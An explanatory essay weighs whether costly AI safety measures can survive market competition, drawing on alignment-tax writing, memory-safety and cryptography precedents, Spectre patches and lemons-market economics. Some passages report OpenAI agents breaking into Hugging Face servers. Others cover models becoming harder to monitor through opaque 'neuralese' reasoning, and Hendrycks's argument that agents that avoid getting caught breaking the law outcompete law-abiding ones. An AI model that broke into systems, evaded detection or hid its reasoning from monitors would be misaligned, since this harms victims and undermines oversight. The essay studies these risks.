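# Must AI Safety Measures Be Nearly Free to Survive Competition?

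## What a safety measure can cost, and what the claim says

Companies that build artificial intelligence compete on how capable their systems are, how quickly the systems respond and how much they charge. To make the systems safer, they also train a model to refuse help with making a weapon, run a second program that watches what the model does, or hold back a release for more testing. Most of these measures make the product worse or more expensive, or delay its release. Researchers call whatever the developer gives up the safety tax, or alignment tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users want. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, which hosts much of this debate, counts developers' time, extra compute (the processing used to train and run a model) and lost performance, all relative to an unaligned alternative.

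If a safety measure leads a company to charge more for a slower or more restrictive model, the company may lose customers to a rival that skipped the safety work, and may then drop the measure to win them back. This is the reasoning behind the claim that only measures with almost no cost will survive competition. The claim leaves much undefined, including what counts as a cost.

### Shrinking the tax or getting it paid

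Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the earliest record of the phrase and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano was describing a tension between making an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and making one that is competent or intelligent.

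Yudkowsky (2017) had already put a number on one form of the tax, lost time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* argued that a careful project needs extra code and extra testing and cannot always take the fastest route. The version on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work in the field, turns this into a proposition for readers to vote on. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computers, one that cuts every corner and one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The careful project needs at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project would take two years, the minimum delay is one year, and if it would take four years or more, the minimum delay is two years. This was a judgement about the ordinary case, since nobody had built a superintelligence by either approach.

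The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere in between.

Christiano's two responses apply to that middle ground. Developers and governments can find ways to pay the tax, which according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* means persuading individual actors to bear it or helping groups coordinate to bear it together. Researchers can also reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align, or by changing other algorithms so that the aligned version costs little more. LessWrong describes the aim as making the extra cost low enough that developers would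 be willing to pay it. That target is looser than zero and depends on how willing the developers are.

Christiano's recent public statements lean towards accepting costs for safety. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November 2026, he called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and said that developers should probably slow down now. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Otherwise, a company that holds back a powerful system may gain nothing, because thieves could copy it. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that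 slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would be "very costly and painful", partly because of this risk. Spending on security now can therefore make a later slowdown less painful.

### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the fullest account of the tax, separating lost performance, development effort and lost time. Leike wrote it after the launch of ChatGPT. He had helped build InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that turned the raw language model GPT-3 into one that follows instructions.

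A performance tax is a loss that users notice. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned model scores less, the difference is the tax on that task. Leike prefers to express the tax as the extra compute the aligned model needs at the time of use to reach Z. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks has a tax of 40% by his arithmetic, but counting only the additional answers, as he does in the two-answer example, gives 30%. Safeguards can also use compute directly, as when a second model reads every answer before the user sees it. The overhead is that extra compute per request, as a percentage of the compute used without the safeguard.

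Leike's commercial example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. He concedes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other respects.

Development taxes are what a developer spends on staff, compute and human raters to make a model safe. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, though he described the figure as rough. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would take up a smaller share of a larger model's budget. He adds that, in practice, a more expensive model also justifies a larger alignment team.

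A delay tax is the time between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months, because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect that speedup to last, because the old training methods would stop working once models did work that people struggle to judge, and developers would have to build new ones.

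Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, had earlier drawn similar distinctions by comparing a system with its rivals. It calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon. A performance tax reduces performance competitiveness, and a delay tax reduces date competitiveness. Cost competitiveness spans more than one of Leike's categories because it covers both development costs and the overhead on every request.

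Kokotajlo illustrated each weakness with a proposal for safe AI, calling his ratings "mere hot takes". He thought training a state-of-the-art system to have human values would cost little and keep its abilities, but would probably take longer to get right, so it does poorly on date. Training AIs to imitate people and then scaling them up could be ready reasonably soon, but he expected it to do less well on cost. Designing a system to avoid having a large effect on the world would be cheap and fairly quick, but the system would make a poor adviser to a head of state because that role requires having effects.

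Which disadvantage makes a project lose depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a world where the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that world, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it needs another 100 days. If AI instead transforms the world economy over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but the effects of a small disadvantage in price or quality can accumulate for years. A claim about what competition allows therefore needs to specify the kind of competition.

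The tax can also change as the technology does. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, pointed out in *Safety tax functions* (2024) that people sometimes talk about solving the alignment problem, after which the spending stops, and sometimes about spending a constant share of resources forever. He reconciles the two by letting the tax vary with how capable the technology is. A measure may take a ruinous share of resources at one level of capability and a trivial share at another.

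### Paying for a system that people can inspect

Some safety measures require developers to give something up so that people can check the system. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes the "black box" problem, in which people can see a model's answer but often cannot follow the process behind it. Written reasoning eases this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a model passes its input through a stack of perhaps 100 processing layers, and harder problems need more steps than one pass provides. The model therefore writes an intermediate result in ordinary language, reads it back in and continues. Developers adopted this "chain of thought" because it made models more capable, and the safety benefit was a side effect. Parmy Olson notes in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new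 security dilemma* that the written steps helped researchers understand how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in 2026.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can mean giving up performance when a better design writes less of it down. A model can send its internal result, a long list of numbers, back through the same layers instead of first putting it into words. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model Astra uses such a technique, called "recurrent depth". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model but leaves less written reasoning for people to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that Astra's depth, the amount of computation it can do before it must write something, is within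 a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. This reply is partly fair, because a developer could reach the same depth by stacking more ordinary layers, which nobody had objected to. But OpenAI also said that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model.

A developer that turns down such a design gives up some performance, and comparisons among its own products will not show the loss because the stronger model never gets built. The size of the loss is uncertain. Anthropic's chatbot Fable, asked by Astral Codex Ten, guessed that doubling a model's depth by looping is worth about 0.03 of a model generation, against roughly 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), which proposes splitting models into modules that people can monitor separately, puts the capability loss of similar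 approaches at the equivalent of a few percentage points in cost. Both figures, the first only a chatbot's guess, suggest that the loss is small now, but it may grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some changes of architecture improve what models can do without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. These are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI concluded from them that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Developers would then have to give up more performance each year to monitor their models as well as they do now.

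In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak et al. (2025) asked developers to consider this effect in their design decisions. But readable reasoning mostly informs the company's own staff. A product is checkable if someone other than the seller can test, inspect or prove its safety, and that also requires the company to give outsiders access.

### What "survive" and "near-zero" mean

A safety measure can be said to survive if some developer adopts it, if that developer keeps it once a rival starts to gain, or if every developer who matters adopts it. Readable reasoning easily met the first standard because it made models better. A design with less of it now performs better, and Astra is an early test of whether developers will keep it. DALL·E 2's restrictions failed the third standard from the start, regardless of what OpenAI later did with them.

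Whether a company's safety measure protects people when rivals don't adopt it depends on who would be harmed. A company that stops its chatbot from giving bad medical advice protects its own customers, whatever other companies sell. But a measure against external harm, which is harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, may not work unless rivals adopt it too. If one company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack and a rival's equally capable model helps, the victim is no safer.

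The term "near-zero" is vague without a number. Leike suggests that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers reach models through a programming interface and can easily switch suppliers. He also describes a use where a tax a hundred times larger would do no harm, because no customer is comparing prices. In his example, a developer has AI systems do alignment research, and before any tax the compute for this costs 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

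The tax also has to be measured against a baseline. Compared with the raw language model, InstructGPT's tax was negative for most purposes, since people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Compared with the same InstructGPT without its content restrictions, the tax may well have been positive, and Leike says the preference figure does not account for those restrictions. A developer could also use the best rival on sale as the baseline, or a design it chose not to build. For the claim, the relevant baseline is whatever the customer could buy instead. For external harm and delay, it has to be what the least careful serious competitor is doing.

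The claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a measure cannot last if users or budget-holders notice its cost, because competition will make the developer drop it or push the developer out of the market. A few clear cases of costly measures that lasted among real competitors would refute this. The weak version is that cost lowers the odds of adoption, other things being equal. Hardly anyone disputes that, but by itself it does not tell a developer whether a 3% cost is tolerable or a 30% cost is hopeless. People often cite evidence for the weak version as if it supported the strong one. For example, the story of DALL·E 2, even taken at face value, shows that one costly measure lost ground, not that every costly measure must.

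Leike's position is between them. He writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain significant alignment taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards", and he assumes that everyone starts from roughly equally capable models. An opponent could dispute either condition.

The first view is that competition will eliminate every safety measure with a cost that customers or rivals can exploit, so safety research should aim for measures that cost almost nothing. The second is that buyers, insurers and regulators will pay for safety they can check. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has some sympathy with this view in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, though he warns that markets take time to adapt. The third is that a developer can bear a safety tax in proportion to its lead over the next competitor. Economists have included this idea in models of a race in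 which each side divides its spending between safety and performance.

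## The case that only nearly free safety measures last

A defender of the strong version has to explain how a market gets rid of a safety measure that many people in it would like to keep. The argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers can tell how capable an AI system is and what it costs, but they can't tell how safe it is.
2. Several developers sell systems of similar quality, and at least one of them skips the costly safety measure.
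3. Much of the damage from an unsafe system is external harm, so even a buyer who could judge its safety would have little reason to pay extra for it.
4. A developer that bears a noticeable safety tax therefore loses customers to a rival that doesn't, and with them the revenue that pays for its next model.
5. Over time the developers that don't pay take most of the market, and the others copy them or leave it. The measures still in use are the ones that cost almost nothing.

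Developers could drop a safety measure even if none of them is reckless. They might all prefer that everyone accept the burden, but each could still drop the measure because it can't make the others keep theirs.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, under the heading "Competitive markets demand low alignment taxes", Leike argues that customers who care about a capability will move to whichever supplier hasn't taxed it. He adds that even a monopolist loses something when its model is less useful, when alignment work makes the investment look worse, or when a paying customer has to wait another month. But he offers taxes "as low as possible" as a goal for researchers, and doesn't predict that every measure with a visible tax will disappear.

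The best source for that prediction is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of the conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

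He illustrates the result with two AI agents working for companies. One follows the rule "never break the law" and the other "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker rule can do everything the other can, and it does better on the rare occasions when an undetected crime would help. Companies that want results will tend to copy it. He thinks good intentions among some developers don't change this, because "others will be tempted to take shortcuts on safety to gain a competitive edge". He grants that there are economic incentives to make models safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them.

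His historical evidence is weaker than his logic. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing millions of games, did not, and later large language models are harder still to understand. Hendrycks reads this as competition wearing away safety at each step. But nobody had sacrificed performance to make Deep Blue transparent for safety's sake. Its transparency came with the only method that worked at the time, and the replacement was enormously better. This shows that developers will give up transparency for a huge gain in capability, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so for a 3% gain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, has an example closer to the choice developers now face over readable reasoning. According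 to the *Overview*, AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors are behaving selfishly in the evolutionary sense, whatever anyone intends, because they reduce human control.

Hendrycks also argues for a broader conclusion, that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. The claim that only nearly free safety measures last requires only that a measure becomes rarer if it slows the spread of the systems that have it. That is hard to dispute, but the speed of the decline depends on how much faster competitors grow without the measure. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the one without the safety measure grows 3% a year faster. The careful developer would take about 74 years to fall to a tenth of the market. If the rival grows 30% faster, it would take a little over eight years, and if the rival's sales double every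 year relative to the careful developer's, it would take about three.

A 10% performance tax could produce any of these outcomes, depending on how readily customers switch. If they switch as easily as Leike expects, AI is towards the fast end. At the slow end, a developer would have decades to reduce the tax before the loss of share mattered. The calculation also assumes that both companies can stay in the market, whereas in a race a small delay can decide the outcome. Formal race models, and a laboratory experiment based on one of them, have explored how the closeness of rivals affects this. Supporters of the strong view can also point to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, which loosened an earlier promise to pause.

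### Memory defences

Computer security offers the best-measured precedent. Programmers wrote much of the world's essential software in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory without checking that it is touching the right data. If a program sets aside room for 100 characters and receives 200, the extra characters overwrite whatever lies next in memory. That may include the return address, the location where the processor continues after finishing the current function. An attacker who replaces it can take control of the program.

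AI closely resembles this case. Most buyers can't tell whether a browser has good protection against such attacks, but they notice when it is slow. In one respect, buyers should be more willing to accept safety measures in browsers than in AI, because the person whose computer gets hacked is often the person who chose the software. If buyers won't accept a slowdown to protect themselves, they are less likely to accept one to protect strangers.

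Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2013 survey of about thirty years of defences, asked why so few of them had reached ordinary computers. They compared each defence's slowdown on standard benchmarks with whether anyone used it in practice. These are some of their results:

| Defence | What it does | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | Stops the processor from running data as if it were code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
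| Address randomisation, standard form | Loads code and data at unpredictable addresses, often leaving the main program fixed | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | Place a secret value before the return address and check that it hasn't changed | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses for comparison | 5% | 12% | No |
| Address randomisation, whole program on 32-bit machines | Moves the main program as well | 10% | 26% | No |
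| Write integrity testing | Restricts each write to the data it could legitimately change | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Restricts jumps to destinations worked out in advance | 16% | 45% | No |
| Baggy bounds checking | Checks that addresses stay within the right block of memory | 60% | 127% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | Enforces complete memory safety | 116% | 300% | No |

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to spread. They noted that some people in industry put the limit at 5%, as Microsoft did in the rules of a security contest. Their data would fit an even lower limit, because every defence in use had an average slowdown that rounds to zero and every unused one had a slowdown of at least 5%. The survey therefore supports the view that a 10% slowdown is usually too much, but it doesn't show whether 2% would have been.

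The two forms of address randomisation make the clearest comparison because they use the same technique. Linux distributions commonly randomised the location of shared libraries, which caused no measurable slowdown, but left the main program at a fixed address because moving it caused a 10% slowdown on 32-bit machines. Attackers could use that fixed address, and the distributions accepted the weakness to avoid the slowdown.

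In the rest of the table, most of the unused defences slowed programs down and also broke something, such as old libraries that nobody had rebuilt to work with them. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overheads of write integrity testing and control-flow integrity fairly low, and blamed compatibility for the failure of both. The shadow stack with a 5% overhead had trouble with programs that handle errors in unusual ways. The table lists no such problem for baggy bounds checking, so its 60% slowdown is a better example of performance alone keeping a defence out of use. All the figures are rough, because they came from the people who built the defences, who measured them on different machines.

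Users also minded some drawbacks more than others. A defence could double a program's memory use, but for most applications this mattered much less than a loss of speed. False alarms, which usually meant crashing a program when nothing was wrong, were unacceptable at almost any rate. Refusals of harmless requests are a similar problem for AI models, and a developer that measures only the extra compute will miss them.

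The defences that spread under competition added little overhead, but none worked well enough. Szekeres and colleagues reported that real attacks had defeated every protection then in common use, typically by making a program leak the addresses that randomisation was supposed to hide. An AI developer that keeps only the nearly free measures could likewise end up with several safeguards, none of them strong.

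### How the cost came down

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, wrote in 2024 that checking every access to an array was once "unaffordable" for programs that needed speed, and that in many applications it still is. He was explaining why C++ had lacked a check that newer languages perform automatically. By then, Google had found that much of this checking could be done with almost no loss of speed.

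Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company turned on checks in the standard C++ library, the collection of ready-made lists, strings and other structures that most programs use. Google turned them on in its Chrome browser in 2022 and later on the servers behind Search, Gmail and YouTube. The average slowdown across its services was only 0.30%, because the compiler could remove checks that it proved unnecessary. Engineers had brought it down from 0.35% by removing a single redundant check. A few critical pieces of code still skip the checks after a safety review, and a very small number of components opted out altogether.

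The checks immediately uncovered more than 1,000 bugs and cut crashes from illegal memory access by 30%. Google estimates that they will prevent between 1,000 and 2,000 new bugs a year. Engineers therefore had a reason besides security to want the checks, much as AI developers first adopted written reasoning because it made models more capable.

The overhead of memory safety fell from SoftBound's 116% to Google's 0.3% partly through better engineering and partly through checking for fewer errors. SoftBound with CETS aimed to catch every memory error, while Google's checks cover common data structures and leave other errors possible. SoftBound was also measured on heavy computing tasks, whereas Google's average includes services that do a lot besides computing. Still, Google's version reached far more users. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes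 how Google worked on it with Apple, normally a rival, and the C++ specialist Herb Sutter reports that the new version of the language, C++26, includes a hardened standard library. The companies shared the development cost, and the remaining slowdown was so small that nobody had much to gain by skipping the checks.

Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors before a program runs, went further. Szekeres and colleagues had dismissed rewriting existing software in safe languages as unrealistic because it would involve billions of lines and some software needs low-level control. Google avoided most of that work by using Rust for new parts of its Android phone system and leaving much of the old code alone. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about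 70%. Google estimates about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, based on one near miss in 5 million lines, and about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++.

Rust also saved time. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than comparable C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. "Historically, security improvements often came at a cost," Vander Stoep writes, presenting Rust as an exception. The comparison is Google's own, and developers weren't assigned a language at random, so the best engineers or the easiest projects may have moved to Rust first. Vander Stoep tried to limit this problem by comparing changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers. He gives no figure for how fast the finished programs run. Even so, once a team has learned the language, Rust looks like a case of what the LessWrong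 entry calls "No Tax", or better.

Hardware removed much of the remaining overhead. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues left new processor features out of their analysis because adding them was "unrealistic". Six years later the chip designer Arm published a design for memory tagging, in which the hardware gives each block of memory a small secret tag and stops any access that doesn't have the matching tag. If a program runs past the end of its own block, the processor stops it because the next block has a different tag. Google offered the feature on Android to users at special risk who opted in. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Apple's version is always on for the most exposed parts of the iPhone 17, with "minimal performance impact", though Apple publishes no number for that impact.

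The project also took about five years, and Apple gave up chip area, processor speed and memory to store the tags. It reduced the number of tag checks by letting redesigned memory allocators, which decide where each program's data goes, handle the larger blocks. From 2020 to 2025, a team of in-house attackers tried to break the system before customers had it. Apple designed it mainly to stop expensive spyware that governments use against a few individuals, and says the vast majority of its users will never be targets. That is a lot of work for a protection most buyers can't observe. It makes sense for a company that sells security as part of its brand, so the premise that buyers can't reward safety is too strong for some companies.

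The memory defences show only that a noticeable slowdown for users usually kept a defence from being adopted, which is a narrower claim than the one they are often used to support. They don't show that a defence had to be cheap to develop, since Google and Apple both spent heavily to keep theirs from slowing users down noticeably. Competition left little room for a performance tax but a fair amount for a development tax, at least at very rich companies. A smaller firm might not be able to spend as much to avoid a slowdown.

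### Verified cryptography

Encryption software offers a second test. The arithmetic that protects a connection between a browser and a website has to be fast, and for decades experts wrote the fastest versions by hand, one processor instruction at a time. A single mistake can expose secrets. Formal verification replaces trust in the expert with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code does what its specification requires. Outsiders can check the proof too, which makes verified code about as checkable as a product can be.

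Browsers adopted verified code when it stopped slowing them down. In 2017, Mozilla added verified code for Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a shared key, to a test version of Firefox (Mozilla, 2017). The code came from HACL*, a library built by academic and Microsoft researchers. Mozilla called it almost 20% faster than the code it replaced, although its figures of 19,500 operations a second against 15,100 amount to a 29% increase. Mozilla added two more verified algorithms in Firefox 60 and sped up its verified code in several later versions.

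Verified code could go into Firefox's security library only if it didn't slow the library down. *hacl nss integration*, an engineer's account of the work, gives the rule as "Performance must not be degraded by any new code." The code also had to be correct, people had to be able to read and change it, and it had to run on every supported platform or have a fallback. Firefox's users never got the chance to reject a slower, verified version, because the engineers in charge had already ruled it out. A safety measure can therefore lose to competition before any customer sees it, so we can't tell from the products on sale how many did.

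Google's path was similar. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) wrote short, general programs with machine-checked proofs and had a compiler turn them into specialised code. They reported that this produced the fastest known C code, whereas fast steps previously had to be written by hand. Google replaced existing implementations in its cryptographic library, BoringSSL, with the verified ones, and Erbsen and colleagues list Chrome, Android and the internet company Cloudflare among the users. In the slides *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, the developers later estimated that their code probably runs in over 95% of browsers' secure web connections.

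This is good evidence that a nearly free measure can spread to almost everyone. It is weaker evidence that one that slows the product can't, because nobody offered browser makers a choice between a proof with 15% lower speed and no proof. Mozilla's entry rule suggests they would have chosen no proof. But Mozilla was giving its browser away in competition with other free browsers, so a proof brought in no extra money. A bank buying encryption hardware might have chosen differently.

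### Spectre and Meltdown

The case that fits the strong view worst also comes from computer security. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the chip's fast memory, and an attacker can infer secrets by timing later operations. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's private memory, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre, in several variants, affected Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

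The main software fix for Meltdown separated the operating system's memory from each program's. This gave the processor extra work every time a program made a request to the system, so programs that made more requests slowed down more. Microsoft told customers that month to expect slowdowns of less than 10% on Windows 10 machines with recent chips, which most people wouldn't notice, and larger ones on older machines, which some people would. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, measured losses of 8% to 19% on some database work. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, expected between 0.1% and 6% on the company's cloud servers before any tuning. The top of Red Hat's range is well above the 10% line from the 2013 survey, but the patches still went out to a huge number of machines.

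Some people did avoid the slowdown. Microsoft left the protections off by default on Windows Server and published instructions for disabling them elsewhere. In 2019 Linux added a single setting that turns off nearly all such protections. It makes most sense for people who run only programs they trust, such as the operators of a closed research cluster. There is no good count of how many machines use it. In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed to drop Spectre protections from software for running computations on Intel's graphics chips. They expected up to 20% more speed and judged that protections elsewhere in the system were enough.

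The fixes that slowed computers most were scaled back or not adopted. In late 2018 Linux developers turned on a further Spectre protection by default, which slowed some tasks by as much as half. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, objected, and the developers soon limited the protection to programs that needed it. Apple writes that no consumer operating system had solved the first variant of Spectre, because general protections against it had a "prohibitive CPU cost". Apple limited the leak on its new iPhones only after it found a partial method that caused almost no slowdown. Even in an emergency publicized worldwide, people would accept a slowdown of several percent but not one of 50%.

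Vendors could impose the moderate slowdowns for several reasons. The makers of the main operating systems knew about the flaws before the public did and released their fixes within weeks of one another, so a Windows user who disliked the slowdown couldn't switch to an equally good system whose maker hadn't patched it. The patches also arrived as ordinary security updates, and refusing them took some effort and left a well-known flaw open. Cloud companies had a further reason to patch, because their customers share machines and one customer's attack could expose another's data.

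AMD, an important rival to Intel, avoided the Meltdown slowdown because its chips didn't have the flaw and Linux left the fix off on them. But a company can't swap the processors in its data centre as easily as it changes its browser, so Intel's customers mostly took the patch and kept their machines. AMD's share of the server market grew a great deal over the next few years, but its new chips were also faster and cheaper, so the patches may have had little to do with it. As with DALL·E 2, Intel's loss of share fits the selection argument but doesn't prove it.

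Spectre and Meltdown are an exception to the premise that customers can switch to a competitor. The publicity also weakened the premise that customers can't see the danger, but even a well-informed buyer would have had reason to prefer a faster, equally good machine without the flaw if someone had sold one. When every seller takes on the burden of a measure at about the same time, or customers can't easily leave, the measure can survive with overhead that would normally rule it out. The strong version is therefore false as a general law about burdensome safety measures.

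The refutation may not help an AI developer much, because companies that reach a model through a programming interface can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code, and AI developers don't adopt their safeguards in the same week. A developer that adds a 10% overhead on its own looks more like a Linux distribution deciding in 2013 whether to randomise the main program than like Microsoft in January 2018.

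## The case that safety which can be checked earns its price

The argument that safety measures must be nearly free assumes that buyers can't tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. People who think safety can pay its way mostly agree that this is true now, but they think it can change. If someone other than the seller could test a system, and buyers trusted the result, a careful developer could sell something a careless one couldn't. The economics behind this idea began with work on used cars, long before there was an AI industry.

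### Good cars and lemons

The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of each item and buyers know only the average. He used the example of used cars, some of which are "lemons" that keep breaking down. Autor (2004) gave a numerical example in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of MIT lecture notes. In his example, a good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000. Their owners value them at $1,600 and $800, so every car would be sold if everyone knew which ones were lemons.

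If half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $1,500, which is what the average car is worth to them. The owner of a good car wants at least $1,600, so he keeps it. Buyers realise that only lemons are for sale and pay $1,000 at most. Good cars stay on the market only if no more than 40% of the cars are lemons.

The same prices can be used for AI. Suppose a business would pay $2,000 a month for an AI service it knew to be safe and $1,000 for one it knew to be unsafe. The safe service costs its developer $1,600 a month to supply and the unsafe one $800, so the safety tax doubles the developer's costs. If half the services are unsafe and buyers can't tell which, the business will pay $1,500, and the careful developer loses $100 a month on every customer. Unlike the car owner, the developer is also tempted to drop the safety measure, which would save it $800 a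 month per customer.

A test that buyers trust reverses this. Even if the careless developer cuts its price to its cost of $800, the business gains only $200 by choosing it, the same as it would gain by paying $1,800 for the safe service. The careful developer can therefore charge up to $1,000 more than its rival, which covers the $800 tax and leaves $200 for the test and for profit. If several developers pass, they will undercut one another until the premium barely covers the tax and the test. So a safety measure can survive in this market if its cost, plus the cost of proving it, is less than the safety is worth to the buyer. Here that allows a tax of 100%, which would be impossible under the strong version of the first view.

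The test also puts pressure on sellers who would rather avoid it. Autor imagines paintings worth anything from nothing to $100,000 to their owners, all equally likely, and worth 50% more to buyers. Without appraisals no painting sells, because the paintings on offer at any given price are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to buyers. If appraisals are free, the owners of the best paintings get them first. Buyers then expect less of the paintings without one, so the next-best owners want an appraisal too, and so on down to the owner of a worthless painting. If an appraisal costs $5,000, owners who value their paintings below $10,000 don't get one, and their paintings don't sell. By the same logic, buyers should suspect a developer that refuses a cheap and credible safety test, but an expensive test could shut out a small developer whose product is good.

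### Buyers pay for harm that reaches them

A buyer pays the premium only if they believe the test and would suffer from the failure it looks for. Akerlof listed other ways to establish trust, such as guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. Both depend on the customer noticing the failure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that buyers of AI could instead watch for failures after release, but this leaves them and everyone else exposed if the first serious failure is irreversible.

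Buyers who trust a safeguard still won't pay much for it if the harm it prevents would fall on others. Suppose a company can buy two safeguards with its AI service. One stops the model from corrupting the company's own records and saves it $80,000 a year on average. The other makes the model harder to use for building a biological weapon, and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. The second safeguard saves the world $9 million a year on average, but a company that would bear a millionth of the damage saves only $9. It will pay up to $80,000 for the first safeguard and almost nothing for the second, even though the second is worth over a hundred times as much to the world. A perfect test wouldn't change the decision, because the company already knows how much the second safeguard reduces the risk.

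The numbers are invented, but the gap doesn't depend on them. It may be wider, because an attacker could use a rival's service that lacks the safeguard, and the safeguard might refuse legitimate biology questions from the company's own staff.

Some safety measures protect both the buyer and strangers. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Someone who pays for good brakes for selfish reasons also protects pedestrians. Similarly, an AI agent that stays within its permissions keeps both the customer's files and a stranger's server safer. Refusing to help with a weapon protects only outsiders, and the private market gives this kind of measure the least support. Some buyers would pay for it out of conscience, and Askell and colleagues stress that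 people who run and work for companies care about more than profit. They analyse profit-seeking companies as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can itself make them behave worse.

### Insurers need something to insure

Liability law can make a developer pay for losses it causes to strangers, and the developer may then buy insurance against that. An insurer that charges careful developers less gives them a reason to be careful even if their customers don't care about safety. If a safety measure costs $3 million a year and cuts the premium by $5 million, the developer saves money by keeping it.

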